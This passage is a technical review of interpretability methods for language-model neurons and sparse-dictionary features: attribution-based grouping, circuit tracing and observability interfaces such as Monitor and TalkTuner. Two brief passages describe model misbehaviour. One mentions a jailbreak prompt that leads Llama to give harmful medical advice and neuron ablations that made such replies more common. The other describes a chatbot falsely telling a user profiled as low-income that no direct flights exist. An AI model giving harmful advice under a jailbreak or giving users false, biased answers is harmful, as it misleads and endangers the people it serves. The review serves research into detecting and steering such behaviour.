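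Each remaining neuron gets an attribution profile with two parts. The input part estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output part gives the neuron's attribution for each candidate answer, for example 2 for "Austin" and −1 for "Texas".

Exemplars and vocabulary projections can miss information because both treat a neuron as if it worked only at the token where it fires. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. On the output side, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position more than half the time, so attention must have carried its effect forward.

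ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles. For every pair, it computes the cosine similarity of the input parts and of the output parts, replaces negative values with zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons respond to the same tokens (a = 0.9) but have nearly unrelated effects (b = 0.1), their similarity is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, their similarity is zero. Grouping neurons that promote "Austin" with neurons that suppress it would make steering less effective, because their effects would partly cancel out. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method. The groups still overlap a good deal, with a silhouette score (a measure of separation from −1 to 1) of only 0.19.

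Finally, each group gets two descriptions. Transluce's fine-tuned explainer writes the input-side description and its fine-tuned simulator scores it, using attributions in place of activations. For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the candidate answers and the group's contribution to each, writes a description, and then predicts the contributions from the description alone. Another Claude model condenses the best description of each kind into a label.

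Arora and colleagues tried this on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for which researchers had already sorted neurons into eight groups by hand. The automated input-side descriptions averaged 0.774, and an expert's averaged 0.779. For output-side descriptions, the averages were 0.812 and 0.648. This second comparison may overstate the advantage of the automated method, which had 20 attempts per group and used Claude as both explainer and simulator. The simulator also seems to have made its predictions on the same prompts that the explainer had seen, which would favor descriptions that list those particular answers.

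Ablation is a stronger test. ADAG formed its own 64 groups from a whole set of such questions, and the experimenters set each group's activations to zero on the Dallas prompt. Most groups had little effect, but some had effects that fit their labels:

| Group set to zero | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
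| "not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

A reader could have predicted most of this from the labels. Without the push towards naming a capital, the model outputs the state, and without the link from Dallas to Texas, it has less information about which state the question is about.

The labels were less reliable in a harder case that Arora and colleagues studied, a jailbreak prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful medical advice. Switching off a group of neurons labelled as redirecting the conversation towards safety made harmful replies much more common, as expected. But switching off a group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" also made them more common, although the label suggests it would make them less common. The method found neurons that affect harmful replies, but someone who relied on the labels to make the model safer could have made it less safe.

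### Descriptions from weights and circuits

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine the input and output sides for transcoder features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what an MLP block does instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Each feature therefore has one direction for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it. The dot product of one feature's writing direction with a later feature's reading direction gives a connection strength that doesn't depend on the input.

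Their first method, WeightLens, uses these weights to find tokens that should activate a feature:

1. It projects the feature's reading direction onto the model's token embeddings and keeps the tokens that stand out. It does the same for the writing direction and the output vocabulary.
2. It looks for earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the list of candidates.
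3. It runs each candidate input token through the model and keeps only those that really activate the feature.

WeightLens needs neither a large collection of text nor an explainer model. Its descriptions did about as well as exemplar-based ones, or better, when a judge model used them to write texts that should activate the feature. They did worse when the test was whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text. The main limitation is that many features depend on context, not just on particular tokens. The method found a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, but only 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. It also can't validate the output tokens, which come from a plain vocabulary projection.

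The second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It traces an activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed to it, and hides the rest of the text from the explainer. It then lets the model generate 15 more tokens and marks those that the feature helped to produce. It clusters texts that activated the feature through similar routes, and the explainer describes each cluster, then merges the descriptions.

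One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B shows why output-side descriptions are useful. Its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", typically in scientific prose about how someone conducted a study. The tokens it fires on, "on" and certain verbs, would not reveal this by themselves and suggest only a grammatical feature. Getting the extra information takes a lot of compute, because every generated token requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

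Neither these descriptions nor the exemplar-based ones were good at predicting the effect of steering a single feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because features are redundant, so others can compensate when one is changed, and they suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits. The large effects of some of ADAG's groups fit this explanation.

### Choosing a description for the task

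Input-side descriptions are the right kind for detection, such as checking whether a model is processing text about elections, because detection depends on what an activation indicates about the input. Transluce's descriptions are much better at this than vocabulary projections. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the feature for events promotes "year" in the output.

Steering calls for output-side descriptions, although interfaces such as Monitor let people pick neurons to steer by their input-side ones. Vocabulary projection takes so little compute that it can be used to make a shortlist from every neuron in a model, at least in the later layers. But a judge given such a description picked the right texts less than half the time for Llama's neurons, so anyone who wants to steer should try the change, preferably on a group of neurons, and read the model's output.

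Neither kind of general description is enough to explain a particular decision. If the model answers "Austin", we need to know which tokens activated a neuron on this prompt and which answers the neuron supported. An attribution profile estimates both. Ablation should then confirm that the neuron or group of neurons affected the answer. The medical example shows why this step matters even when the label seems to explain the answer.

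## Neurons or dictionary features as the unit of description

Some of the methods discussed so far describe neurons, and others describe dictionary features. The choice affects how well a short phrase can fit a unit and how much of the model the descriptions cover.

### The case for each unit

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training. Their number is fixed, and together they determine exactly what an MLP block adds to the residual stream. They also keep their place in the network during further training, whereas following a learned dictionary through training takes extra computation, as Arora and colleagues point out. Choi and colleagues suggest that even neurons' mixed meanings may be worth seeing. If a "bible" neuron fires on unrelated text because several concepts share it, the overlap could be one source of the model's mistakes.

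The argument for using dictionary features is that a neuron that mixes several things is hard to describe. If a dictionary has a separate feature for each of those things, a short phrase can be enough to describe each feature. Dictionaries can also cover the outputs of attention blocks, which have no MLP neurons.

One cost of a dictionary is reconstruction error, because the vector it rebuilds never quite matches the original. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, measure the match by explained variance:

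explained variance = 1 − |x − x̂|² / |x|²

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and the bars mean length. If x is (3, 4) and x̂ is (3, 3), the explained variance is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The missing 4% could be something that later layers need, so He and colleagues also put the rebuilt vector into the model and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. In circuit studies, researchers often keep the missing part as an extra "error" unit so that the parts add up to the original vector, but nobody knows how to describe this unit.

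Another problem is feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for cities, while a larger one has separate features for Canadian cities and European capitals, and a still larger one divides those again. There is no obvious place to stop, so the number of features partly reflects the dictionary size the researchers chose. He et al. see splitting as an advantage because they found that it lets wider dictionaries capture new features.

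Absorption is harder to notice. Training rewards a dictionary for using few features at a time. It could represent "Toronto" with a "city" feature and a "Toronto" feature, but it needs only the "Toronto" feature if that feature's direction already includes the part that means "city". The "city" feature then fires on other cities but not on Toronto. The description "city names" looks right but omits this exception.

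### Half a million neurons, 21 million features

Llama Scope is a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues trained them at four positions in each of the 32 layers, in two sizes. At three of the positions, SAEs rebuild the residual stream after the layer, the attention block's output or the MLP block's output. The dictionaries at the fourth are transcoders. These are the counts, next to those for the neurons that Transluce described:

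| Units | In each layer | In all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| MLP neurons, counting each polarity | 28,672 | 917,504 |
| Features at one position, small dictionaries | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Features at one position, large dictionaries | 131,072 | 4,194,304 |
| Features at all positions, both sizes | 655,360 | 20,971,520 |

The small dictionaries for one position have only 14% more features than there are neuron polarities, while the large ones have more than four times as many features as there are polarities. Describing the features in the large dictionaries at Transluce's price of 2.3 cents each would cost about $96,000, compared with $21,125 for the neurons. Dictionaries of different sizes at the same position overlap, and those in neighboring layers probably do too, so the total of 21 million features is not a count of separate concepts in Llama.

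Standard SAE training adds a penalty for each active feature to the reconstruction error. He et al. instead kept the K strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero. This reduced active features per token from about 150 to 50, with explained variance and text prediction as good as before or better. After training, they replaced the top-K rule with a fixed threshold. Under the top-K rule, a feature could be set to zero just because other features were stronger, which would confuse anyone trying to describe it.

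The dictionaries were trained on the base version of Llama, before its chat training, so their performance on fine-tuned models had to be checked separately. Transluce's neurons come from the chat version, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Which unit is easier to describe

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares the two directly, using the fuzzing and detection tests. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each unit from 40 short texts, then judged it on texts from the unit's whole activation range. Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 or, in a second version, the 256 most active on a token. These are the median scores, where guessing would give 0.5:

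| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

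The features score much higher than the neurons in both models. Dictionary size can't fully explain the gap, because Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons per layer and the dictionary with 16,000 features still scores much higher. Llama's neurons do especially badly, scoring about the same as an untrained SAE, whose scores are 0.55 and 0.54.

High scores for dictionary features don't prove that the model uses them, since SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also score well. But this isn't evidence that neurons are a better unit of description. If the task is to write a phrase that fits a unit over its whole range of activity, the high scores are still strong evidence for dictionary features.

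Neurons do much better when only strong activations count. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used a sorting test, in which a judge model has to tell apart the texts that activate different units. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their top texts. When the texts came from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores. This fits the high simulation scores of Transluce's descriptions, which come mostly from top exemplars, and the low scores in the table.

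Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether single units can be used to recognize particular concepts. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight comparisons, which covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The exceptions were tasks about specific pairs of words, so they built a larger test with 1,500 such pairs. The best neuron for each pair separated texts with the pair from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. But in the text that activated the chosen unit most, the neuron almost never fired on the pair itself, while the dictionary feature did so for 75.6% of the pairs.

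The 0.988 figure is misleading because a neuron that responds to many place names could separate texts containing "New York" from most other texts, but "New York" would be a poor description of it. Dictionaries have an advantage for rare, specific things like this.

### Testing a circuit for verb agreement

When explaining how a model produces an answer, the more important question is how many units are needed to account for the behavior. Arora and colleagues used a standard test of subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". For each of the test's four sentence patterns, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

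They measured behavior by m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they kept its units at their real activations and set all other units of the same kind to their averages. They then did the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping the rest:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with neither) / (m of the full model − m with neither)

completeness = (m with only the rest − m with neither) / (m of the full model − m with neither)

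"Neither" means that all the units are at their averages. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.2 with only the rest. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness. The second measure is necessary because neurons outside the circuit may also be able to produce the right verb. In that case the circuit's faithfulness would still be high, but so would its completeness score.

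Earlier studies comparing neurons with SAE features mostly treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block maps 14,336 neuron activations to 4,096 output coordinates, and each neuron contributes to nearly all of them. Preserving one neuron's effect therefore requires keeping many output coordinates but only one activation. This helps explain why circuits in the base version of the model were about 100 times smaller when built from activations than from output coordinates. They were also about 100 times smaller in Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

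The earlier baseline was therefore biased against neurons. But even with the right activations, when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to pick the units, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

### A better way to pick the neurons

In the paired test, integrated gradients compares the neuron's activation on the original sentence with its activation on the altered one:

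attribution = (v − v′) × average slope between v′ and v

Here v might be the activation on "The parents" and v′ the activation on "The parent". The slope is the effect on m of a small change in the neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues averaged it over ten steps, each of which needs a separate backward pass through the model to compute the gradients.

RelP needs only one backward pass. It uses gradients from a simplified model that treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization step, and the sigmoid part of SiLU as constants. The simplified model gives the same output as the original on the given input, but its gradients are easier to work with.

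The MLP block still multiplies two sums together, so the method would count contributions twice. For example, if a neuron has a gate value of 2 and a second factor of 3, its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28, where 0.88 is the sigmoid of 2. The gate's contribution is its value times its slope, 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28, and the second factor's contribution is 3 × (0.88 × 2) = 5.28. These add up to 10.56, twice the actual activation, so RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication.

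With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. RelP also slightly improved circuits made of features from MLP outputs, but not circuits made of features from the residual stream. Neurons kept their advantage over most other units when Arora and colleagues selected them without the altered sentences, which matters because real prompts don't come paired with altered versions.

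RelP freezes the attention pattern, so it doesn't measure a neuron's effect on where later heads attend and could underrate neurons that matter for that reason. This evidently did little harm in the verb test, since Arora and colleagues evaluated the chosen neurons in the original model. On a separate benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients. A simpler method that takes one ordinary gradient also scored 0.08, so the evidence that RelP is better in general is weaker than the verb results suggest.

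### What 200 neurons can and can't do

This test counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units. A six-token phrase therefore has about 2.75 million neuron units, and a circuit of 200 contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

The circuit explains only part of how Llama chooses a verb. The test covers only MLP activations, so the attention blocks apparently keep working as usual. The neurons outside the circuit also stay at their averages on verb-agreement sentences, and these averages probably supply much of what the sentences have in common, such as the prediction that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore mainly has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural.

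The connections between neurons are far less compact. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weaker links between them. They needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

The comparison with dictionaries was also limited. Arora and colleagues used Llama Scope's small SAEs, though they allowed error units into the SAE circuits, which if anything helped the SAEs. They didn't compare neurons with transcoders, which many recent circuit studies use, and this could matter a lot. *Sparse Transformer* compares transcoders with SAEs on a model designed so that only a few neurons contribute to each MLP output, which means the true directions are known. On average, the transcoder's directions were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than those of an SAE trained on the MLP outputs, and its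 final error was 3.8 times lower. Because neurons are the correct units in this model by design, the experiment can't show whether they are the best units in an ordinary model, but it suggests that SAEs are not the strongest alternative to neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues took their question about the capital of the state containing Dallas from a study that Anthropic researchers had done with dictionary features. These are the six groups of neurons that they picked by hand, using Transluce's descriptions, from the 257 with high attribution:

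| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| state | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| say a capital | 4 | "capital", in all four |
| say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They find it striking that the six groups match the categories in the earlier study. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they knew those categories when they chose the neurons, and they left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Labeling a neuron "Dallas" is also questionable when its description is mainly about Houston.

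The steering results don't depend on the labels in the same way. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states, as expected from the label. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged, possibly because other neurons carry the same information, or because the group affects the probabilities without changing which answer comes first.

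Multiplying an activation by −4 reverses its sign and makes it four times as large, which may produce values that never occur when Llama processes ordinary text. The result is more convincing for L23/N8079, the single neuron that can switch the answer from the capital to the state, because the multipliers stayed between 0 and 2 and the effect held for most of the 50 questions.

Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from these circuits by hand. Each is in a different layer, between layer 2 and layer 23, and they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They are always active, so they don't seem to carry task-specific information, and it makes sense to leave them out of a diagram about Texas. But they had enough attribution to pass the threshold, so a person had to separate the neurons that help explain the answer from those that only contribute to it.

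### A precise role and a misleading description

A small circuit can still be made of neurons that each have many meanings. A neuron might determine whether the model writes "have" or "has" but do something unrelated in other texts. A test that uses only verb-agreement sentences would not reveal this other role.

For example, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each neuron, they computed the probability that a sum ending in a given digit gets a higher attribution than one that doesn't. For every digit, they found a neuron with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. As a check, they also looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the remainder after dividing by 3 or 7, which isn't useful for adding in base 10. Those probabilities stayed between 0.4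 and 0.6.

The negative side of neuron 10677 in layer 21 has a probability of 0.999 for sums ending in 1, but Transluce's description of it is about the word "and" before lists. The negative side of neuron 10436 in layer 28 has a probability of 0.990 for sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents and history. A reader could perhaps guess the second neuron's role in adding numbers from its description, but not the first one's.

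The descriptions in the verb circuit had similar problems. The positive side of neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, according to Arora and colleagues, but its description begins "words indicating qualities or categories". Another neuron's description is about the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), though the neuron seems to respond to plural forms of this verb in both Spanish and Portuguese.

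In each of these cases, attribution identified a neuron with a clear role in the task, but the neuron's general description missed that role or covered only part of it. These results are good evidence that a few neurons can account for certain behaviors, but they don't support the idea that each neuron has one meaning. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is why they later built ADAG to group and label them automatically.

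### A reply from the dictionary-learning side

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who work on transcoders at Anthropic, took these results as a challenge to explain what transcoders add if neurons can do so much. Much of their answer is that transcoders partly relearn neurons.

To compare the two, they needed a single reading direction for each neuron, but Llama's neurons read from the residual stream with two lists of weights. When the gate value is large, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is close to a simple product. That product can be rewritten as a difference of squares:

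(w1·z) × (w2·z) = ¼ [((w2 + w1)·z)² − ((w2 − w1)·z)²]

The activation is strongly positive when z lines up with w2 + w1, and strongly negative when it lines up with w2 − w1. Each polarity therefore has its own reading direction, and the two are roughly at right angles. This is another reason to describe the polarities separately, as Transluce did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with higher shares in larger models. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

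A similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose match, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. But the activations match well. For a typical neuron feature, the neuron's activation predicts with an AUC of at least 0.977 whether the feature fires.

The features fire only about a third as often as their neurons, which suggests one reason they are easier to describe. A neuron feature may be much the same unit with many of its weaker, more mixed activations removed. Someone describing neurons could also ignore weak activations, but the neurons in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues scored badly even when only the 32 most active on each token counted, so this kind of cutoff is not enough by itself.

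Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well each kind of unit can replace an MLP block. Keeping only the strongest neurons gave much worse results than using transcoders. When they trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones than with transcoders, even though the reconstructed vectors were still further from the real ones. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behavior.

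That's plausible, but the comparison is tilted toward neurons because the linear map was trained to keep the model's predictions the same, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reproduce the MLP block's output. Since the map has to be trained, neurons also lose the advantage of needing no training, at least for this purpose. On another measure, which depends on how much of a circuit runs through describable units instead of error units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders beat the neurons at practical sizes, though simpler transcoders did not.

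The evidence on repeatability is more favorable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared separate training runs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point:

| Features in the dictionary | Features with a close match in the other run | Neuron features | Neuron features with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
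| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the neuron features in the largest dictionary reappeared, compared with about 1% of the others. The claim in the paper's introduction that only neuron features recur is slightly too strong, because about half of the recurring features in that dictionary are not neuron features. Neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations in these transcoders, far less than in the Gemma Scope transcoders, so their importance depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary.

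A feature that doesn't recur when a dictionary is retrained can still be meaningful. Many such features correspond to interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents, and different runs may divide the same material in different ways. But retraining limits how long a set of descriptions stays useful. Descriptions of Llama's neurons apply to every copy of the same model, while someone who retrains a large dictionary would have to describe nearly all of its features again.

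## How Monitor and similar interfaces show internal activity

To understand what Llama is doing with a particular message, a user needs to know which of its 458,752 described neurons matter for that message. Monitor, which Transluce describes in *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (October 2024), tries to identify them. It has a chat window next to a display of what was active inside the model.

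In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan and colleagues ran the trolley problem and 53 other moral prompts through Monitor. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one.

### Ranking the active neurons

After Llama answers the user's message, Monitor computes the activation of every MLP neuron at every token of the conversation, including Llama's reply and the hidden tokens of the chat format. A 700-token conversation produces about 321 million activations.

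Sorting them by size wouldn't work well because neurons have different scales. One neuron may often reach 4, while another rarely gets past 0.2. Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme value for the same neuron:

score = activation / extreme quantile

On the positive side, the quantile is the value that the neuron exceeds on only one token in 100,000. On the negative side, it is the value that the neuron falls below equally rarely. Here are three invented neurons:

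| Neuron | Activation | Extreme quantile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| C | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Neuron B ranks first, even though neuron A has the largest activation. The score measures how unusual an activation is for a given neuron, not how much the neuron adds to the residual stream.

Dasdan and colleagues inferred from Monitor's published code that its default filter keeps only activations beyond each neuron's own extreme quantile, but their data don't fit this very well. On typical text, this filter would let through about nine neurons per token, or at most 6,400 in 700 tokens, but Monitor listed between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons per prompt. Activations beyond the quantile should also normally score at least 1, but the scores averaged about 0.8 even after they dropped the negative ones, which made up 38% of the rows. The public site may have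 used a looser filter than the one they inferred, and they say they did not verify their reconstruction on it.

Users can also choose a token in Llama's reply and rank neurons by attribution, their estimated contribution to that token. This is closer to what most people want to know, because a neuron can contribute to a token even when its activation is ordinary for that neuron. Attribution works best when the answer is a single word, such as "Austin". A moral recommendation can take a whole paragraph, and earlier words may have already determined the recommendation by the time Llama writes "pull".

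### Hiding the uninteresting neurons

Many neurons have descriptions that wouldn't help a user. Transluce trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled descriptions to recognise these, and Monitor hides them by default.

Some still get through, including a neuron whose description is about the text fragments "Bar re" and "Bar ra". In 25 of the 31 trolley prompts that Dasdan and colleagues compared, it was among the five highest-scoring neurons without an ethics-related description.

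Wrongly hiding a neuron is more serious than wrongly showing one because the user doesn't see the mistake. The classifier scores how interesting a neuron's description is without considering what the neuron is doing in the current conversation. If someone is investigating why Llama gets a sum wrong, the filter could easily hide the neuron for sums ending in 1, because its description is about the word "and". Users can change the filter, but they would need a reason to suspect that it had hidden something important.

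### The AI linter

Even after filtering, the list is far too long to read. Monitor's AI linter looks for themes in it. The name comes from linters in programming, which flag suspicious lines of code. It works like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description. For example, one neuron's description gives the context of "a lever trigger action" and three quoted phrases, which could become "pulling levers and triggers".
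2. An OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, turns each short description into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm starts with every description in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters, until the closest two are more than 0.6 apart.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads the descriptions in each cluster, writes a name for it and rates how similar they are, from 1 for the most similar to 7.
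5. Monitor shows the clusters that have at least three neurons and pass the rating.

The distance between two descriptions is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The distance between two clusters is the average over every pair with one description from each. Suppose "train stations" and "railway timetables" have a similarity of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3, so they merge. "Cargo ships" is 0.5 away from the first and 0.65 from the second. The average, 0.575, is below the 0.6 cutoff, so "cargo ships" joins the cluster even though its distance from "railway timetables" is above the cutoff. GPT-4o-mini then has to generate a name for this transport cluster that covers all three descriptions.

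In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI described embedding their neuron explanations, clustering them and asking GPT-4 to label each cluster (quoted in Willison, 2023). Monitor applies a similar method to the neurons active in one conversation.

For the lever message, these were the five largest clusters:

| Theme of the cluster | Neurons |
|---|---|
| rail transport and train operations | 137 |
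| science and medicine | 133 |
| mathematics | 92 |
| chemistry | 89 |
| sports | 89 |

The rail cluster makes sense, but the message doesn't mention medicine, chemistry or sports. Many neurons in Llama may have descriptions about these subjects, so that some of them are active on almost any text. The size of a cluster would then depend partly on how common its subject is in the database. Comparing each cluster's size with its usual size on unrelated messages would help to show how much the message itself contributes.

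### Tracing a cluster back to the evidence

A user who doubts the sports cluster can open it to read its neurons' descriptions, then open a neuron to see its exemplars with the active tokens marked. This check is useful because a cluster's name is several steps removed from any activation. Choi and colleagues' simulator tested each neuron's description, but Dasdan and colleagues point out that the pipeline never tests a cluster's name against its neurons' activity.

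Going back through the steps can show where an error came from. If the individual descriptions aren't about sports, the naming step went wrong. If they are only loosely related to sports, describing competition or strategy for example, the shortening or clustering may have removed the difference. If the exemplars don't fit a neuron's description, the error came from the original explainer. Errors of this last kind are likely to be common, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found many even among OpenAI's best-scoring explanations.

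However, the neuron may be responding to something in the trolley conversation other than what appears in the exemplars. To check this, the user has to look at the tokens in the conversation where the neuron fired.

The linter groups neurons by what activates them, so a cluster can mislead even when its neurons' descriptions are accurate. Some neurons in the rail cluster could make Llama more likely to recommend pulling the lever while others make it less likely. ADAG avoids this problem by also grouping neurons by their effects.

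### Neuron pages and circuit graphs

OpenAI's neuron viewer is more like an encyclopedia. Every neuron in GPT-2 XL has a page with its explanation, score and strongly activating texts, and Bills and colleagues also built displays of the connection weights between neurons. All of this information is stored, so a reader can look up a neuron but can't type in a message to see which neurons respond to it.

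Neuronpedia's feature pages apply a similar idea to dictionary features. Each page shows a feature's description, exemplars and the output tokens it promotes. Users can also test the feature on their own text or use it to steer the model.

Neuronpedia also has circuit graphs, which show how features contributed to a model's output on one prompt. Each feature is a point in the graph, and the links between points are attributions. A graph can show a route from "Dallas" through a Texas feature to "Austin", whereas Monitor's attribution list would show the relevant neurons without the connections between them. But a graph takes much longer to read, and someone usually has to group and label its features by hand.

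### A dashboard for ordinary users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes a much simpler approach. Its interface, TalkTuner, shows what a chatbot seems to assume about the user. A panel next to the chat lists the chatbot's best guess for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four start as "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on.

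The units behind this display are linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the residual stream of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older chat model from Meta:

p = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here x is the residual stream vector, θ is a list of learned weights, and p is the probability that the user belongs to a certain group, such as adolescents. People rarely label their chats with their age and income, so Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of each kind. To get x, they add the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and take the residual stream at the sentence's final token.

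On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Language models wrote those conversations too and were told to make the user's group apparent, so the probes may do worse with real people who give fewer hints.

Users can also pin a trait, for instance by setting the gender to male, and see how the answer changes. TalkTuner then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in ten of the model's layers while it writes. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions per trait. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 had to work out which answer went with which setting. These are the lowest and highest results across the four traits:

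| Vector taken from | Accuracy at reading the trait | Correct matches after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on the added sentence | 94–98% | 80–93% |
| Probes trained on the end of the user's message | 91–96% | 93–100% |

Guessing would match half of the answers correctly, so both kinds of vector work. But the probes that were slightly better at reading a trait were worse at changing the model's behaviour. Similarly, a description of what activates a neuron can be accurate without predicting the neuron's effect on the output.

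Some of the effects would be hard to notice without the controls. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

They then had 19 people talk to the chatbot in several scenarios. Participants appreciated seeing the model's assumptions, which helped them expose biased behaviour and increased their sense of control. This is encouraging, but 16 of the 19 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. People can also feel in control without understanding the model, since a high confidence percentage might make someone feel better informed even when it's wrong.

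The main designs differ in what they show and how directly they connect it to the model's answer:

| Interface | Unit | Live or stored evidence | Causal measure on display | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron viewer | neuron | stored | none for the user's own text | no |
| Neuronpedia feature page | dictionary feature | stored, with live tests | estimated effect on output tokens | yes |
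| Neuronpedia circuit graph | linked dictionary features | computed for one prompt | attribution | yes |
| TalkTuner | probe for a user trait | live | none, but users can pin a trait and compare answers | yes |
| Monitor | neuron or cluster of neurons | live activations, stored descriptions | attribution | yes |

TalkTuner is by far the easiest to read, but it covers only the four questions its designers chose. Monitor can show a subject that nobody thought to look for, though the user has to decide which of several hundred clusters are meaningful. Dasdan and colleagues got an average of 575 clusters per prompt.

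### Fifty-four moral prompts

Dasdan and colleagues wanted to know how much of the activity that Monitor displays has to do with ethics. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "fairness", "harm" or "safety". They made exceptions for 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense. They then ranked the neurons for each prompt by Monitor's score, leaving out negative scores:

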